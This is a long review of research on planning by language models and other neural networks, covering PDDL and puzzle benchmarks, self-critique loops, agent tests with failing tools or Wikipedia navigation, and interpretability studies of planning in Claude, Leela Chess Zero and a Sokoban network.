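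Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised the disguised versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance by noticing a grid with objects to push. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model treated a jumbled list of facts about blocks as a set of towers, which the researchers attributed to prior knowledge of Blocksworld. But Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised the other four domains, and the number of tasks it solved in them fell only from 141 to 134 with the disguise. This small drop is much stronger evidence against the retrieval explanation than o1's scores were.

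Many of the valid plans were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for the lift. A model that made an uncorrected error on 1% of steps would complete a plan that long about once in 35 million attempts, so GPT-5's error rate must have been far lower, at least on this kind of task. But running a lift is repetitive, and a long plan doesn't necessarily involve many difficult choices.

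The study accepted any valid plan, however long, which makes some domains much easier. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, but it adds unnecessary moves whenever part of a stack was already right. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

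Classical planners also need far less computing power and memory. They ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks than on ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A classical planner is the obvious choice for a problem already written in PDDL, but a language model becomes more useful when nobody has written the PDDL files.

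### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months before GPT-5 came out, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 handled small towers but almost never succeeded beyond about eight discs, which take 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

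In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, and the number of moves doubles with each disc, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 discs at most. Some models had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

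Lawsen also objected to the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

The second objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They also dropped towers of more than 12 discs. But the output limit can't explain failures at eight discs, where the answer takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well below the limit and suggested that models were stopping early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move at eight discs typically came around move 40. Stopping early would leave a solution incomplete, but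 it wouldn't explain an illegal move in the part already written.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the answers short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. In River Crossing it reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which take nearly 200 crossings. These cases are easy despite their length, because with four seats one pair can keep rowing back to fetch the next. The hard cases were four or five pairs with three seats, where few sequences of crossings work.

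The Apple study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but its general conclusion was too strong. The Hanoi program shows that a model can state the rule. Applying it 255 times without a mistake is a different ability, and an agent that can run programs doesn't need it. There was also no fixed limit of about a hundred moves, since Corrêa and colleagues collected valid plans of more than 200 steps from models without tools.

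### Counting squares in a corridor

A similar dispute could arise over *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), which found that performance declined once a puzzle needed more than about 25 moves. Its puzzles reduce Sokoban to a corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B did well on short corridors and failed almost completely on the longest, which were 100 squares long.

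Such a corridor offers no choices, so the model only has to work out its length from a row of identical characters and write the same move that many times. Monti and colleagues believe miscounting is the main cause of the errors. They also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner, for which it had to describe the corridor in PDDL, but this helped only a little. The descriptions were nearly always well formed, but many gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner solved a different problem from the one set.

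In the first version of the paper, Monti and colleagues suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published version, they attribute the decline to accumulating errors instead, which fits the evidence better. This explanation also helps explain how stronger models could solve real Sokoban tasks with several boxes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. A PDDL file names every square and lists its neighbours, so the models don't have to count characters. Monti and colleagues also used medium reasoning effort for the OpenAI models and limited every answer to 32,768 tokens, which models often used up by repeating themselves.

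### Choosing well as well as acting correctly

When a long plan fails, the model may have made a bad choice or carried out a good one incorrectly. Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues (2025) built *HeroBench*, a test that can often distinguish these errors. The model plays a character in a simulated fantasy world and usually has to defeat a particular monster. It must work out which equipment would win the fight, given the monster's strengths and weaknesses, then gather the materials, make the equipment in the right workshops and go to the monster. The prompt contains all the rules. The model writes the whole plan as a program before a simulator runs any of it. The easiest tasks take about 40 actions and the hardest over 900.

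xAI's Grok-4 completed 91.7% of the 180 basic tasks and GPT-5 completed 83.9%. Anokhin and colleagues then made the 20 hardest tasks harder. The character now had to practise its crafts before making anything advanced, and the prompt listed attractive equipment that was impossible to make. Grok-4 completed 65% of these harder versions and GPT-5 completed 20%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 22% of the basic tasks only because it chose the wrong equipment, and 1% only because it made errors in carrying out the plan. For this model, deciding what to make was harder than listing the hundreds of steps needed to make it, the reverse of the problem in the corridors. On the easiest tasks, reasoning first helped the small model Qwen3-8B more than extra attempts did. It found a working plan for 65% of these tasks within ten attempts when it reasoned first, but for only 45% within 200 attempts when it did not.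 All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is closer to everyday planning. It asks models to plan trips of several days, minute by minute, and to fill shopping baskets at the lowest price. The models must search databases for flights, hotels, products and other information. Some requirements are not stated in the request. For example, a museum may be closed on the chosen day, or a more expensive item may qualify for a coupon that makes the whole basket cheaper. Programs check the results, although a language model first converts each written itinerary into a fixed format.

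In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, got 44.6% of all tasks completely right, and 35% of the travel tasks. It scored about 86% on average for meeting individual travel requirements, but a single mistake makes an itinerary incorrect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that models were worse at detecting limits hidden in the databases than at following the user's stated wishes, and often failed to check the whole plan for consistency.

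These scores rose quickly. By March 2026, on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 58.9% overall and 61.5% on travel. The team had also corrected some faulty shopping answers, which raised GPT-5.2's overall score to 48.2% but left the older models' travel scores unchanged. In June, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter tracking AI benchmarks, listed Qwen 3.7 Plus at 62.3%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so all the scores in these studies are best read as minimums for what current models can do.

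### What the problems leave out

The PDDL tests are easy to check partly because their world is simple. The files contain every relevant fact, and each action has exactly one result. If the delivery problem with two routes were written this way, the task file would specify whether the bridge was open, so phoning ahead would be pointless and a fixed list of actions would be enough.

These tests also have no opponent acting against the planner. In chess, a list of ten moves may be useless after the opponent's first reply, so a player needs a policy that covers many replies. HeroBench has monsters, but the outcome of each fight follows from the numbers in the prompt.

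DeepPlanning does make the model look for information, but the databases don't change during the search, and the trip never takes place, so events such as a cancelled flight can't disrupt the plan. PlanBench includes a replanning exercise in which something unexpected happens partway through, but the prompt describes the change, so the model doesn't have to notice it or have prepared for it.

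## Tests of whether models can judge plans and handle surprises

In the formal tests, a program judged every plan and the model only had to produce one. Most real tasks have no such program. An agent working alone has to judge whether its plan is good enough and decide what to do when a step fails. Researchers have tested these abilities separately from writing plans.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

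Because plans are easier to check than to find, some researchers hoped that a model could improve its own plans by criticising and rewriting them. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tried this with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. They prompted GPT-4 to write a plan, then used a separate prompt to ask it whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong. The next request for a plan included this criticism. They repeated the process until GPT-4 approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed.

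GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in a single attempt and 55 when it critiqued its own plans in a loop. It solved 88 when the validation program VAL judged the plans instead. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that came out of the self-critique loop.

That figure overstates how readily GPT-4 approves plans, because the loop stops once it approves one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4's judgement on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it approved 18.6% of the invalid ones. A loop gives GPT-4 repeated chances to make this mistake. If it cannot solve a problem and each wrong plan has an independent 18.6% chance of approval, the probability that it approves one within 15 rounds is 1 − 0.814^15, or about 95%.

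Stechly and colleagues also used the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours.

| Problems solved, % | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges and reports first error | Program judges 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
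| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded right answers and went on to worse ones. It also rejected 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans.

For the last column, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question afresh up to 15 times, without feedback, and kept the first answer that passed the program's check. This preserved most of the gain, so the criticism mattered less than having many guesses and a reliable check. Blocksworld is a partial exception, since 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%, against 87% with feedback.

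### The LLM-Modulo loop

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a division of labour based on these results. Suppose a user wants a five-day trip within a budget. The language model writes a candidate itinerary. Translation modules, which may use the same model, convert it into the form each *critic* needs, such as a list of costs or a timeline. Hard critics check correctness; for example, one adds up the prices and another looks for overlapping bookings. Soft critics, which can be language models, comment on style and preferences.

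If the itinerary passes every hard critic, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The controller can also steer the model towards a quite different candidate. People take no part in this loop. Experts help write the critics' rules once for each type of problem, and users fill in missing details of their request before planning starts.

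Any plan the system returns satisfies the hard critics' rules, however unreliable the model is. The plan may still fail in practice if those rules are wrong, for instance if the budget critic uses last year's prices. The system also returns no plan unless the model eventually generates a workable one. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. On a travel benchmark, critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold from 0.7%.

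Developers still build planners that rely on checks from outside the model. *SAGE* (2026), for example, replaces the model's criticism of its own plan with hand-written rules that check each action.

### Self-checking since then

Later work shows that a model's judgement depends heavily on how it checks the plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told the model to go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does.

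With these instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro raised its own score on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when it took a majority vote of five judgements. It reached 91.5% with VAL as the judge, so its own judgement was nearly as useful as the program's. The improvement depended on the instructions. On problems with up to seven blocks, the loop raised the score from about 56% to 79.5% with them, but only to 57.5% when the prompt just asked the model to evaluate the plan by reasoning step by step.

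False approvals remained the most common error. VAL still did clearly better on these larger problems, at 92.7%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve in Blocksworld. All of these models date from 2024.

Current reasoning models probably do much of this checking as they write, since those tested by Corrêa and colleagues produced long valid plans in a single attempt. So the old claim that language models cannot verify plans is too strong when the prompt contains all the rules.

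The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* states that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own work as agents was correct, unless they have the right answer to compare it with. When the LongCat team's model stopped improving during reinforcement learning, the team had it practise grading its own attempts, which sped up the rest of the training.

Better prompts don't help every model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared six ways of prompting and three agent designs across four models, in 1,800 validated runs. Asking for written reasoning or an explicit plan raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points for three of the models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, nothing beat a plain request. The choice of model made more difference than the prompt or the agent design.

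### Predicting what an action will do

Checking a plan action by action means simulating it. The rules of Blocksworld specify the result of every action, but a website comes with no such rules, so the model has to predict what a click will do.

Models are fairly good at recognising the result of an action. In *R-WoM* (2025), they saw a computer's state and an action, then chose which of two states came next. The wrong option was the most similar-looking state from the same session. Models chose correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

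Writing out the next state is harder. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even strong models often predicted the next state of a text game incorrectly when the change was non-trivial. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes the player had not caused. Models trained on records of an environment did much better than models that were only prompted. Both kinds of model accumulate errors when they predict several steps in a row, each from the previous prediction.

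Developers have begun to train models specifically to predict the results of an agent's actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what an agent will observe next in seven settings, including web search, Android phones and the command line. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) considers several replies that a customer might give before it predicts one, a simple way to allow for contingencies.

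A prediction can also be nearly right and still useless. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that the usual scores measure overlap in wording, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. For example, a predicted shop page might differ from the real page only in the words "sold out", which could change whether the agent tries to buy the item.

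### Searching through a model's suggestions

A program can use a model's suggested actions and predicted results in a search. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model suggests several next steps and rates the partial solutions, and the program continues from the best ones. RAP also has the model predict the state after each step, and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by sampling what might follow it. LATS uses a similar search but combines the model's ratings with feedback from the environment.

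In these methods, the model that suggests the steps also does much of the evaluation, so a search can use a lot of computation pursuing the model's own mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues make this objection to Tree of Thoughts. They argue that, in its Game of 24 test, any guarantee of a correct answer comes from an external arithmetic check, and that the model's criticisms were often wrong.

Even so, an imperfect simulation can help a model choose actions. WebDreamer, described in *World Models* (2026), has a model predict the results of several browser actions before choosing one. It did substantially better than agents that only reacted to each page, although its predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

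### When the best-looking step is a bad start

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a *greedy policy*. It scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score. A van driver who scored actions by immediate progress towards the customer would never phone ahead about the bridge.

The paper proves that choosing the highest-scoring action at each step can go arbitrarily wrong. If the policy scores action a above action b, there is a possible world in which a leads to a dead end worth nothing and b leads to a reward of any size. *Beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans instead of just one, fails in the same way if enough dead ends score higher than the right first step. Simulating one step further and counting the rewards found there can solve some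 problems on which every policy that chooses the highest-scoring action earns no reward.

The proof applies to scores that leave out the future. If the score were a perfect value function, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best policy. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead can also fail if the important reward comes just after those steps. Only experiments can show how much of the future a language model's scores already take into account.

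Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a network of facts that contained a route to the answer. They also built in traps, which were first steps that scored well but led to bad outcomes.

| Strategy | Chose the trap first | Recovered after first error | Correct on complex questions |
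|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The strategies compared did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start correctly, and all of them failed when the agent was forced into the trap.

In the proposed method, FLARE, the model suggests a limited number of actions, and the program simulates paths that begin with each of them, by default three steps deep. A language model compares whole paths and scores them. The program passes each score back to the actions along its path, so a first step's score reflects what it leads to. The agent then takes only the best first step and repeats the process from its new position, which lets it drop a plan that has started to look worse.

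The last column of the table averages results from four models, each in two agent designs. In one design, the small Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE got 73.9% of the complex questions right, while GPT-4o choosing one step at a time got 68.6%. The comparison favours lookahead, however, because the network of facts determines exactly where each link leads, so FLARE had a perfect world model and needed the language model only to suggest actions and judge the results.

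A test in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, makes the broader conclusion less certain. Adding FLARE to a ReAct agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search. Explicit lookahead clearly helped models that chose each step by how plausible it looked. Training on outcomes may achieve much the same by teaching a model to consider consequences.

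### Tools that stop working

The findings so far concern choices made when the agent has accurate information about its options. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an option fails. Its 327 shopping-related tasks draw on 1,665 tools, such as one that looks up a refund's status. An agent can't see the whole list, so it has to search for tools, use one to get, say, an order number, and then find another that accepts order numbers. Even the shortest solutions take five to nine calls to different tools.

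With no tools blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 77.06%, and GPT-5.4 reached 51.90%. The researchers then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest.

The drop from 51.90% to 11.36% overstates the effect of the surprise alone. The agent has to notice that its usual route is closed, but the task has also become longer, and accuracy fell with length even when every tool worked.

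Some replacements returned an error message, while others failed silently, for instance by giving a refund's status as "tuna". Silent failures did the most damage. After one, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later call 55.9% of the time, whereas no model ever used an error message that way. Models seldom mistook a similar-sounding tool for the right one.

Even without blocking, in 72.4% of its failures GPT-5.4 made some progress, took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, so a lack of options was seldom the reason for failure. GPT-5.4 usually ended by declaring that it could not find the answer, although it had been told in the prompt that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until it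 ran out of turns.

Liu and colleagues also tried to keep agents from giving up. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points. This is surprising because in Blocksworld, a reliable verdict on each attempt raised GPT-4's score from 40% to well over 70%. One possible reason is that a failed Blocksworld plan can simply be discarded, while these agents had to continue from a long record of their own false starts.

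### Going round in circles on Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a game in which promising routes often turn out to be dead ends. The model starts on one Wikipedia page, such as "Banana", and has to reach another, such as "Ferrari", by clicking links, within 30 steps. At each step it sees the titles of the current and target pages, a list of the pages it has visited, and up to 50 links.

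| Games won | Easy (3–4 links apart) | Medium (5–6) | Hard (7–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |

The hard games have no human score. On easier games from a public website, people won 98.5%, while Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won them all and took fewer unnecessary steps.

Ziomek and colleagues tested models' knowledge separately from their planning by asking whether one given page linked to another. Among models without reasoning training, those that knew more about the links won more games. Most reasoning models did better than their knowledge predicted, by up to 20 percentage points. This suggests that reasoning helped models use what they knew, although knowing whether two pages are linked isn't quite the same as thinking of a useful page.

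The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, by rewarding it for choosing the link closest to the target. A model that learned this perfectly would win every game without looking ahead, because the distance to the target works as a value function. Qwen's success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games, but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, and it never won a hard game.

Stronger models often failed by revisiting pages. Gemini 3 returned to a page at least once in 86% of hard games. It won about a tenth of those games and all of the hard games in which it never went back. Some of this link is expected, because a player who is lost for 30 steps has more time to repeat a page, and going back can be sensible. But Gemini was plainly stuck in many games. In one, it was trying to reach the page for the Indian village of Rojhuwas and spent most of its last 23 steps moving between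 the pages for the nearby towns of Bawal and Rewari.

In the games that the researchers read closely, the models nearly always noticed that they were repeating themselves, but often carried on anyway. This may be partly because the prompt lists the pages visited but omits the model's earlier reasoning, so the model has a record of where it has been but not of why it left or what it was looking for. In one game, Gemini chose "Athens" from the "Parthenon" page at step 9 and again at step 15, for much the same reasons. When it was back on that page at step 26, it recognised the loop, chose "Ephesus" instead and went on to win.

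## Signs of planning inside trained networks

A program that always takes the highest-scoring action may still be planning if its network works out where each action leads while computing the scores. Behaviour alone can't show whether the program is planning, because a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same moves. Researchers have therefore looked for plans inside the networks.

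### Reading a plan and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called *activations*. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. Most of the studies below look for activations that represent a future action or situation and affect what the network does now. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call this planning only if the network also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences.

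Researchers test whether the representation exists by training a *probe* to predict something from the activations, such as the network's action ten steps later. A probe is a small program, often a weighted sum. It may compute the answer itself even if the network doesn't represent it, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

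The network may also contain information that predicts its choice without using that information to choose. Suppose a network drives the delivery van and its activations encode that it is raining. If the bridge usually closes in the rain, a probe could use this to predict that the van will take route B, even if the network doesn't use the weather and selects the route only when it reaches a road sign.

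An *intervention* changes a network's activations without changing its input. If researchers replace the representation of route B with that of route A, and the van then crosses the bridge, the representation helped to determine the route. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming, describes a position in the text where a probe can read the coming rhyme as merely "compatible" with planning. It calls the position causally active if swapping in the activations from a run with another rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

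### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

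When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit" in the original model, the words in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". Another poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without intervention the model ended the second line with "night". When they switched on the feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same change had an effect only at the line break.

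Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the copy may have had no feature for the planned word. Across all the study's tasks, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Signs of rhyme planning vary between models. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), changing activations at the line break can steer the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Llama has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", but the feature does not become especially active at the line break. This rules out a plan at the line break, though Llama could still hold one elsewhere. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme changed the earlier words of the line more than random variation did in models with 8 and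 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

### Preparation or by-product

Probes can often predict a few of the tokens a language model is about to write. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) offer two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, what the model computes to predict the next token happens to help with later ones too.

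A language model might compute information specifically to help with later predictions, or later positions might just reuse information it computed for the current prediction, known as breadcrumbs. Ordinary training allows both. Later positions can read earlier results, so the loss at each position depends on the computation at every position up to it. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position i to reduce the sum of the losses at i and all later positions. Wu and colleagues devised *myopic* training, which adjusts it only to reduce the loss at i. A myopic model can still use earlier results, but its training doesn't reward it for preparing them. If it predicts as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to achieve that performance.

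They first built a task in which preparation helps. A small transformer receives a series of random numbers x. At each position it must usually repeat the current number, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it is much easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store the result.

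The ordinary models did this even when p was 0.01 and each sine had only about a 10% chance of being needed. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a network of GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved about 94% of that reduction. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 figure is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

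*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Gemma 2, features that formed through pre-caching contributed less than other features to predictions up to five tokens ahead.

These results are compatible with the rhyme study. Most sentences don't need a particular last word, so planning that happens mainly in verse would barely show up in an average over ordinary text. The breadcrumbs explanation doesn't rule out planning either. A poet with "rabbit" in mind starts the line in a way that leads to it, so representing "rabbit" at the line break helps a model predict the next word.

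The task also matters in networks trained from scratch. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held a good deal of information about more distant ones. This evidence is correlational, like evidence from probes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer that picks a move in a single pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square.

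The team selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to mate, the network's internal representation of h4 should contain information about the rook move before either side has moved.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered the position so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered version into the original. Copying the activations for the square where the third half-move would land was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37%.

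They also found a component that often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect that would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Given the square where the first move would land, a probe identified the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

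The puzzles are a favourable sample, because the team kept only hard positions that Leela got right. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves. The effect of the fifth varied greatly with the type of position, and a probe detected the seventh only weakly.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also used positions with two good lines and found that disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other. This suggests that Leela considers more than one line.

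Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

Leela's developers trained this version to imitate searches by an earlier version, rather than to learn from the results of its own games. Imitation can therefore produce look-ahead, at least when the examples come from a program that looked ahead.

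### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

The network in the Sokoban studies did learn from reward alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained it by reinforcement learning on puzzles with four boxes, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps a memory between moves. It solved 99% of new puzzles of the standard difficulty.

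Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One sign was that the network benefited from extra time. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder puzzles, its success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler network with memory didn't improve.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of the same design. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when a route turned out to be blocked. During extra thinking steps, the arrows predicted the network's later moves increasingly accurately.

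Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activations to represent the squares on the short route as never used and to represent the correct direction at the start of the long route. When made in the last layer, these changes led the player to take the long route in 98.8% of cases and to push a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

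Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, intervened on the network as it played harder, standard puzzles. Their results show that how well a plan can be read from a network's activations can differ greatly from how well editing those activations changes the network's behaviour.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the move as intended |
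|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Many of the failed box interventions would have pushed a box somewhere it could not be recovered from. When the researchers counted an intervention as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the figure for boxes rose to 82.5%. The middle column alone could therefore make the network's plans for its own steps look nearly as firm as its plans for the boxes.

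The study also partly explains why waiting helps. In puzzles that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time. The network often gained time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it started to circle and improved faster than usual while it circled. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circling.

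Whether the network compares plans is less clear. Bush and colleagues saw signs, in the way its plans changed, that the network evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) offers a mechanism that fits both observations. The network's memory contains board-shaped grids, many of which represent a direction of movement. Learned weights extend a path from square to square, and these weights encode part of a world model that nobody supplied. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. A network like this can therefore drop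 a bad plan without scoring whole plans.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path grids had stored from one step to the next, the success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 grids. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 grids.

### How far ahead the networks looked

| Network | Furthest event found | Evidence that it affects the present choice |
|---|---|---|
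| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Last word of the next line, about seven words ahead | Injecting another word changed the ending in 70% of 25 poems |
| Leela | Seventh half-move, weakly | Strong for the third half-move, variable for the fifth |
| Sokoban network | Box moves 50 steps ahead, over 90% of them correctly predicted | Interventions changed single moves and choices between two routes |
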